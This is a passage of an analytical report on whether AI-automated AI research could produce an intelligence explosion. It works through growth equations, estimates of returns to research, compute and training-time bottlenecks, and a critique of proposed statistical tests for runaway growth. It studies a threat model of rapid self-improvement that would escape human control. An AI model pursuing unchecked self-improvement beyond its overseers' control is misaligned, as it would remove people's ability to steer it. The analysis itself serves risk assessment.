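Even if suppliers always caught up, the Earth receives a finite amount of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing demand would reach several physical ceilings. If demand grows exponentially at a rate r, it reaches a ceiling after

t = k/r

where k is the logarithm of the ceiling divided by present demand. Demand would have to grow about 8,600-fold to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which makes k about 9.1. At 15 percent a year, this takes 60 years. For waste heat to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, k is about 10 and the time is 67 years.

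The arithmetic is right, but the calculation applies the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, 15 percent, to the world's entire energy production, 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.6 exajoules. Starting from that level adds about 40 years to each date. Nachtrieb and Smith's own simulation treats AI and other demand separately. In it, the deuterium in the oceans, the largest fuel store they consider, lasts until about 2200, 30 years longer than the formula gives.

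Their more general point, that the growth rate matters far more than the size of the resource, still holds. At 15 percent growth a year, raising the ceiling tenfold delays reaching it by only 15 years, while halving the growth rate doubles the time it takes to reach the ceiling.

The same formula gives a much earlier date for ordinary electricity supplies. In 2023 the United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts. If AI's power demand kept growing by 75 percent a year from 10 gigawatts in January 2026, it would exceed that average in about seven years. Growth in AI's power use will therefore have to slow to the pace at which countries can build power plants and grids, decades before sunlight or waste heat becomes a limit.

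## Progress from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips

A company whose supply of chips and power has stopped growing can still find better algorithms, and each improvement gets more work out of the same chips. If AI systems do the research, those gains also enlarge the research workforce. This feedback loop is the main way progress could accelerate despite a limit on compute, because it needs neither new buildings nor extra earnings.

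### When AI systems do the research

Once AI systems can do the research, the size of the workforce depends on how many of them the available chips can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number for OpenAI, whose chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million people, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as present ones.

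With AI researchers in place of human ones, L in Jones's equation is C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1, where λ is the exponent on research effort and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. This r is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once, and is unrelated to the r in the capital equation. The stock of chips appears only in the constant δ·C^λ, so a limit on chips slows progress but doesn't affect whether it accelerates.

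The equation L = C·A works best for algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run AI. Algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training give a company a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues point out that the equation holds for training algorithms only if capability gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. All existing estimates of r use training efficiency.

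### Estimates of the return to research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared efficiency growth in three fields of AI with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. Their central estimate of r is 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). All are well above the estimate of 0.32 for the whole American economy.

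A count of papers on language models misses some of the research behind them. For example, language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, its spending on compute grew by about 130 percent a year and its staff by 85 percent, while the efficiency of training language models rose by 110 percent. If compute makes up two thirds of the research budget, total effort grew by 115 percent a year, which puts r at 0.96. The choice between two reasonable measures of effort thus moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

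Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the higher estimates were right. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current pace for training efficiency, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

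A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times the progress, although Jones's model does not allow λ above 1. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 gives 23 months instead of 17. The table keeps λ at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | halves in 24 months |
| 1 | the same | none |
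| 1.05 | 3% shorter | tenfold after 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | tenfold after 37 months |
| 1.39 | 18% shorter | tenfold after 23 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | tenfold after 14 months |

So r must be well above 1 to produce an explosion in the sense of years of progress within months.

The return cannot stay above 1 forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI does the research, algorithms can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching a ceiling. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the efficiency gain passes 10^6 after 19 months and 10^16 less than three days later. No laboratory could train and test new systems that quickly, so the minimum time for a round of improvement would slow the process long before then.

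### Whether research needs more experiments as well as more thinking

AI systems that do research need compute both to think and to run experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, more thinking on a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping, and the limit on compute binds again.

How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, which is 0 for strict complements. Suppose that experiments and thinking have equal weight and that progress is proportional to research effort. For σ below 1, unlimited thinking with a fixed amount of experimental compute then raises the pace of progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

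| σ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.61 | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 0.89 | about 300-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of a 30-fold limit, beyond which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI systems could not speed up algorithmic progress. If σ is slightly below 1, progress cannot accelerate endlessly, but it can still accelerate enormously.

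Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

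In the middle case, where compute is two thirds of the research budget, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their central estimates fall short, and only the top of the interval for language models, 3.21, is high enough.

Better algorithms also let a fixed stock of chips run more useful experiments, provided that small experiments can show what works in large systems. In that case, if A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs double, so neither becomes scarce, and the condition is again r above 1 for any value of σ. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs, the number of useful experiments does not change, because better algorithms make the largest runs more effective too.

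Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from companies' behaviour. When compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs should raise compute per researcher by σ percent. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that companies can easily substitute compute for labour.

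They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments that a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. With this change, the estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs strict complements.

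We cannot tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it to one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would matter little. But assuming a constant ratio also holds the number of near-frontier experiments fixed, and the second version can be tested only if that number varies. The second version explains 98 percent of the variation, but this is partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

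The first version is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. The table above shows that the possible speed-up would still be very large.

### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. The MIT FutureTech group attributes most past gains in efficiency to such algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) from the group compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, which the transformer replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

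They extrapolated this widening gap to a typical compute budget of 2023 and added the other improvements they could account for:

| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The gains in the first two rows depend on the amount of compute used and make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. In runs of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 compute budget, total progress over the period could be as low as 20-fold. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues warn that these figures are sensitive to the measured slope for LSTMs.

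If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, rising compute can look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer every year with a growing compute budget and no algorithmic improvements. The developer's measured efficiency grows by 63 percent a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all if it is an ordinary transformer. The 63 percent growth would disappear if compute stopped growing. Estimates of r come from years when compute grew rapidly, so they are probably too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

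However, fixed compute would have prevented less than 88 percent of the progress. At 2017 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to modern transformers already gave about a 77-fold gain. A laboratory whose compute budget was frozen that year would have missed only the later growth in that gain.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how scale dependence could break the loop:

I = min(A, C)·C

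Suppose C is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000 or to a million, adds nothing, because capability cannot exceed C². If C then doubles to 200, capability jumps to 40,000, because the algorithms are already good enough (A is above 200). In this example, automated research on fixed chips brings a burst of progress that ends when capability reaches C².

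They also suggest why the problem may be smaller than past experience implies. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at larger scales. AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has measured how much of this kind of progress is available. The search may also be harder on fixed chips because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, an algorithm that matters at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

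### How much each new model has to speed up research

AI does not yet do all the research, so whether the loop is strong enough today depends on how much each new model helps. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for the research loop, without any extra earnings, as

r · e(R, I) · e(I, A) > 1

Here R is total research effort, including people, experiments and AI researchers. In the fully automated case, where R is proportional to A, the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition is again r > 1.

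They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Across models, one more point takes about 17 percent more effective compute, or 15 percent in the logarithmic terms of the formula. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year. With r at 1, a 17 percent gain in efficiency takes 17 percent more research effort. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive, in logarithmic terms, to supply the extra effort needed for the next point.

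To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

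Several things suggest that 9 percent is too high an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs compute, so it speeds up less than the people doing it. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the other inputs stay the same, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

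But the average may understate the current gain per point, because the early points probably added much less than the recent ones. If the first eight points made researchers only 20 percent more productive, the last eight must have multiplied their productivity by a further 3.3. That is 15 percent per point in logarithmic terms, which is right at the threshold. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

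The threshold is also uncertain. Using the estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all stages of development, and leaving the other inputs unchanged, raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 percent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the rate of efficiency growth is unchanged, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

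AI may also help with only part of the work. If a training run spends half its time on each of two processes and AI makes one of them ten times as fast, the whole run is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that process took no time at all, the run would be only twice as fast. When METR tested an AI agent on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agent found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from one agent and one task, but it suggests that easy gains can run out quickly.

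### More capable AI and cheaper AI

A large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace an excellent one, so Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

In his model, progress accelerates on fixed chips only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If AI can do half of all research tasks and σ is 0.61, research output can rise to at most 5.9 times what people achieve alone, even if running the AI takes no compute, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

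Each kind of improvement has its own return, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli gets a return of 1.07 by dividing its continuous growth rate of 92 percent a year by the 86 percent growth rate of laboratory staff. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

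Both returns have wide margins of error. In 49 percent of simulations that vary all the inputs, both returns exceed 1, and in 80 percent, efficiency has the lower return. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. His four sources estimate this rate at 117, 99, 92 and 9 percent a year. The lowest estimate includes only the scale-independent part of the gains measured by Gundlach and colleagues. If it were the right figure for fixed chips, the return to efficiency would be about 0.1 and the loop would fizzle out.

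His model leaves out experimental compute, so it does not address the objection that experiments could hold research back. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Direct evidence of acceleration appeared in November 2026. After studying Anthropic from the inside for several months, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

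Under its formal threshold, Anthropic has to report "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation of research is a plausible cause. The company said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that it already has. Other figures support this conclusion. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

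The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and his co-authors belong, changed its forecasts sharply between August and November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, all the authors expected that 2027 would probably bring AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

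A 1.7-fold speed-up is close to what the calibration would suggest. If AI made staff four times as productive and labour made up a third of research effort, effort would rise 1.6-fold. A single rise does not show that the loop sustains itself. If r is below 1 and AI's help stops growing, the pace falls again as ideas get harder to find.

The relevant quantity is the gain from each further model. If progress is proportional to research effort, a factor of 1.7 spread over the 16 points since February 2025 is about 3 percent per point. If the last four points had produced all of it, the figure would be 13 percent, close to the threshold. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout this period, so METR's estimate shows that AI speeds up research when compute is growing, but not whether the speed-up would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

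## The time each round of improvement takes

An AI system can't speed up research until its developer has trained, tested and deployed it. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of this process the generation time. The equations so far set it to zero, which assumes that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. A minimum generation time limits growth even when chips, power, data and money are unlimited.

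### Why fixed rounds cannot blow up

In Roodman's example economy, each round adds the square of the current amount. If growth were continuous, this rule would make the amount reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose capability I starts at 1 and follows the same rule in rounds of three months. Only eight rounds fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount to a finite number, so capability is still finite. With rounds of this length, capability is also finite at any other date and under any other rule for the size of the gains.

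Blow-up therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some fixed date, which means that the rounds have to keep getting shorter. Ord proves that capability blows up exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up without limit, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and carry capability past every level. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the total gain is finite, capability never passes some finite level.

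Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the first condition is. In one, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies capability, I, by 2^I. If capability starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years, but it never blows up because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability. Both conditions hold, so capability blows up, but this takes about 100 years, and after the first million rounds capability has reached only 15.

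Growth can therefore be fast even when a proof shows that it cannot blow up. In the squaring example, capability passes 10^52 within two years. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress, but the type of growth would stay the same.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum length

In Solomonoff's example, the first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the next half a year, and so on. These doublings meet both of Ord's conditions, because they take 4 years in total and their gains add up to infinity. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because engineers need that long to build and test a new system.

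| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | no finite value | 512 |
| 6 | no finite value | 8,192 |

The first four doublings take 3.75 years in both columns, so an observer at that point could not tell from past growth whether there was a minimum. After that, with the minimum, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth at 16-fold a year.

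Growth is exponential from then on only because each round still doubles the speed. If AI researchers on faster computers got more done in each three-month round, growth would be faster than exponential but would still not blow up. The doubling time of capability would shrink towards zero, while the generation time would stay at three months. Ord warns against confusing these two times, because only the generation time determines whether growth can blow up.

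The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that Solomonoff's argument holds without repeated doublings. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

### Faster than exponential without a blow-up

On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A. If each contributes the same amount, dA/dt is proportional to A and growth is exponential. Ord suggests that each researcher might instead become slightly more productive as the group grows, because there are more results to build on. If this effect is proportional to the logarithm of the group's size, then in suitable units A follows the equation that the first section gave for growth that outpaces every exponential but never blows up:

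dA/dt = k·A·log A

Dividing by A gives d(log A)/dt = k·log A, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 4 after one year, then 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, 4.3 billion. The percentage growth rate also doubles every year.

In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but finite occupies a narrow zone between exponential growth and blow-up. Duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of that zone. When rounds have a fixed length, any gain that rises more than proportionally with capability produces this type of growth. Ord therefore regards it as the default for AI that improves AI, and a blow-up as the special case.

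### Which rounds could get shorter

Generation times vary enormously, depending on what the AI is improving:

| What AI improves | Time per round |
|---|---|
| The machines that print patterns on chips, when a new method has to replace the present one | decades |
| Chip production and data centres | years |
| Pre-training | months |
| The software around a finished model, such as its tools and instructions | seconds |

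Factories and construction sites are unlikely to speed up as fast as software. Changes to the software around a model already take almost no time, but Ord expects them to soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. Most of the disagreement is therefore about pre-training.

A pre-training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense. Developers have used longer runs to put more compute into each model, but they could choose shorter ones if faster research made a model outdated before its training had finished.

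Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how developers could use more efficient algorithms to shorten training instead of training better models. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Forethought's rough central estimate is that software has to double in efficiency five times before AI researchers improve it twice as fast. One more doubling, used to halve training time, makes the whole cycle twice as fast. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

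The delay is larger if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought also modelled a case in which AI had just taken over all research and progress was already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version, efficiency reached infinity after 5 months if there was no retraining, 10 months if the first training run had taken 30 days, and 16 months if it had taken 100 days.

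These calculations let training time shrink towards zero, which is the assumption Ord doubts, but they can still help establish when a minimum training time would matter. If each halving of the cycle takes six doublings of efficiency, shortening a three-month run to one month takes a 730-fold gain, and shortening it to one day takes a gain of about 500 billion-fold. A minimum of a month would therefore limit progress fairly early, but algorithms may well reach their own ceiling before a minimum of a day matters.

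Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Running more chips side by side allows more experiments at once, but finishing a single chain of calculations sooner takes faster chips or better methods. He compares this to trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

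In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that current tools can keep productive at once, whichever is smaller. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises the second number. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may only bring a higher but steady growth rate. Nobody has yet measured which case applies to AI research.

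Lighter changes, such as improving the same model repeatedly after pre-training, could avoid some of the waiting. Chan and colleagues mention this option but say there is no direct evidence of how far it can go.

### From human speed to saturation

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If each round improves capability by a roughly constant percentage, he expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

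1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The version of Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum goes through the second and third phases. If computing speed could rise at most a millionfold, it would reach that limit before the end of year 8 by growing 16-fold a year.

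An equation that predicts a blow-up would stop fitting in the third phase, but progress would not have slowed, since the third phase has the highest percentage growth rate. Ord suggests that, besides the ceilings on hardware and algorithms mentioned earlier, a lack of training data on skills that are hard to put into words could start the fourth phase.

### The reproduction number

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and the time between infections determines how fast. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar test to AI research. His "recursive reproduction number" is

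R = χ·a/σ

Here a is the percentage by which 1 percent more capability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The symbol σ, unrelated to its earlier uses, is the percentage by which the same 1 percent increase makes further progress harder. If a is 2, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1, then R is 1.2, and an extra gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is below 1, the effects of an extra gain fade from cycle to cycle.

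In the fully automated model of the previous section, χ·a is λ and σ is β, so R equals the return to research, λ/β. Burtsev describes the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues as closely related to his own. What his model adds is the delay before a gain improves later research, τ. However many chips and researchers a company has, an extra gain grows at a rate of at most

ln R/τ

Each cycle multiplies an extra gain by at most R. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, the gain grows at most 1.44-fold a year. More compute brings growth closer to this limit but not past it. Shortening the cycle to three months raises the limit to 2.07-fold a year.

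Rising difficulty can end the amplification. Burtsev puts capability on a scale from 0 today to a ceiling of 1, with 0.5 standing for artificial general intelligence and 0.8 for superintelligence. Burtsev assumes σ is 2/(1−x) at level x, so difficulty rises without limit near the ceiling and R falls towards zero. In the table, χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1, and the delay is half a year.

| a | Levels at which R is above 1 | Years to reach 0.5 | Years to reach 0.8 |
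|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, feedback never amplifies itself, but progress still reaches the higher level 22 years sooner. In the third, amplification ends well before the halfway point, but the time saved remains. A breakthrough that raised the ceiling could push R above 1 again, so progress might come in several bursts.

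The dates themselves mean little because Burtsev chose the values of a for illustration. He also based the 24 years in the first row on expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, far later than the recent forecasts in the previous section.

Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 on their own, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's advances, R for the pair is 1.1. Gains can then grow from one round to the next across the industry, even though neither company could sustain that growth alone.

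### Whether overlapping rounds act like a continuous process

One objection to counting rounds is that researchers don't wait for one round to finish before starting the next. Teams improve data, algorithms and tools at the same time, and a large company could start a new training run every day. Ord notes that even the feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker gets louder in steps. When the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and at shorter distances people hear a continuous rise.

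Progress that comes in discrete steps can still blow up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models progress as separate ideas that arrive at random, and more often as efficiency rises. If AI does all the research, this process is certain to blow up when the return to research is above 1, and cannot blow up otherwise. As the ideas become smaller and more frequent, the blow-up date approaches the date given by the continuous equation.

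A fixed delay does prevent it, even if progress is perfectly smooth. A company that starts a three-month run every day gets a new model every day, but each was designed with the help of systems that are three months old. Li and colleagues represent this by letting the AI workforce depend on efficiency a time D ago:

dA/dt = k·A(t)^(1−β)·A(t−D)^λ

Over any period of length D, the workforce depends only on what happened before the period began, so it is finite and can add only a finite amount to A.

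With a return to research of 1.39 and efficiency initially growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, efficiency becomes infinite after 17 months in the version without a delay. With a three-month delay, and A constant before the start, it has grown only about tenfold by then. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency doubles every 6.4 months, a growth rate equal to Burtsev's limit of ln R/τ.

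The proof assumes that every improvement comes after a delay, and Li and colleagues say that it does not cover systems with a second, instantaneous feedback channel. No real channel is instantaneous, but a loop that takes one second can run 31 million times in a year, and its growth over that year could be almost indistinguishable from a continuous blow-up until some other limit stopped it. The objection therefore succeeds if the fastest loops can sustain acceleration without waiting for a newly trained model. Ord doubts that they can, because an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own tools is still limited by the underlying model.

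## How to tell from data whether a limit binds

A system with a feedback exponent of 0.8 can look much like one with an exponent of 1.2 for years, although only the second has runaway growth on fixed resources. Jafari and colleagues propose statistical tests to tell such cases apart, using records of power, bandwidth, data and benchmark scores.

### The proposed tests

Their main test estimates p from past capability scores. If dI/dt = k·I^p, taking logarithms gives

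log(dI/dt) = log k + p·log I

This is a straight line with slope p. If capability rises from 100 to 200 while the yearly gain rises from 20 to 46, the slope is ln(46/20)/ln(200/100), or 1.2. An analyst fits the line to a window of data, then moves the window forward in time to see whether p changes.

Scores are noisy, so every slope has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. The test rejects the hypothesis that p is at most 1 only if the slope exceeds 1 by more than 1.645 standard errors. If the hypothesis is true, the test wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time.

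A second test compares the percentage growth in compute, power, input-output bandwidth and memory bandwidth for each 1% growth in capital. In the model of Jafari and colleagues, compute cannot outgrow any of the other three in the long run, so the slowest-growing of them limits how much compute can add to the total feedback exponent, p_tot.

The decision rule allows runaway growth if the estimate of p_tot is above 1 over some period in which no resource ceiling binds. It rules out runaway growth if the estimate is at most 1 and the rate of improvement stays within an envelope that meets the Osgood condition.

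Comparing growth with ceilings is unreliable because the ceilings change. At the largest data centres, compute has grown 1.4 times as fast as power, one of its supposed limits, because chips do more computation per watt. Growth rates also don't show how much slack there is. If a bakery's oven capacity, mixer capacity and sales all grow by 10 percent a year, you can't tell from those rates which machine has spare capacity.

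### How much data the slope test needs

Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent observations, m, that the slope test needs:

m = (z₁ + z₂)²·V / (δ²·W)

δ is the amount by which p exceeds 1, W is the variance of log I within the window, and V is the variance of log(dI/dt). z₁ is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a p above 1. If V and W are equal, detecting p = 1.2 takes about 155 observations (6.18/0.04). Detecting p = 1.1 takes four times as many, and p = 1.05 takes 16 times as many.

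V must be the scatter of log(dI/dt) around the fitted line, although the paper defines it as the total variance of log(dI/dt). When p is 1.2, the line alone makes the variance of log(dI/dt) 1.44 (1.2²) times the variance of log I, so the two variances could never be equal.

At one independent observation a month, 155 observations take almost 13 years. Testing the same model more often adds little, because its scores are not independent, and measuring capability at shorter intervals makes each gain harder to measure. Suppose every score has an error of 3 percent and capability rises by 10 percent between measurements. The gain is the difference between two scores, so its error is about 4.2 percent of capability, or 42 percent of the gain. Measuring twice as often halves the gain, so the same error is 85 percent of it. About one in eight measured gains is then negative and has no logarithm.

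A longer window is more useful because, if capability grows steadily, doubling the window doubles the number of observations and quadruples the variance of log I. But this only helps if p stays the same throughout the window, which is doubtful while AI is taking over more of the research.

### When the test finds nothing

If the slope test does not show that p is above 1, Jafari and colleagues use that result and the envelope to certify that growth cannot run away. This treats a lack of evidence that p is above 1 as evidence that it is not. A slope of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.15 passes their test, even though the best estimate is above 1, and so does a slope of 2.5 with a standard error of 1. With 20 observations and equal variances, a system whose true p is 1.2 passes 77 percent of the time.

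Poor data therefore make the certificate easier to get, although the paper describes its tests as "intentionally conservative so they fail safe under ambiguity". To support a claim of safety, an analyst would have to start by assuming that p is at least 1 and reject that assumption only if the slope is more than 1.645 standard errors below 1. One passage in the paper calls for a confidence band around the estimate, but the final decision rule only compares the estimate with 1.

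The envelope does not fix this, because whether it meets the Osgood condition depends on how Φ behaves as capability goes to infinity, and the data cover only the levels AI has reached so far. Jafari and colleagues also estimate Φ by fitting a curve to the observed rates and then check that the rates lie below it. But a fitted curve runs through the middle of the data, so about half the observations will lie above it whatever the true process is.

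Ord argues more generally that no finite record can confirm or rule out a blow-up unless one makes strong assumptions about the equation. For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and follows

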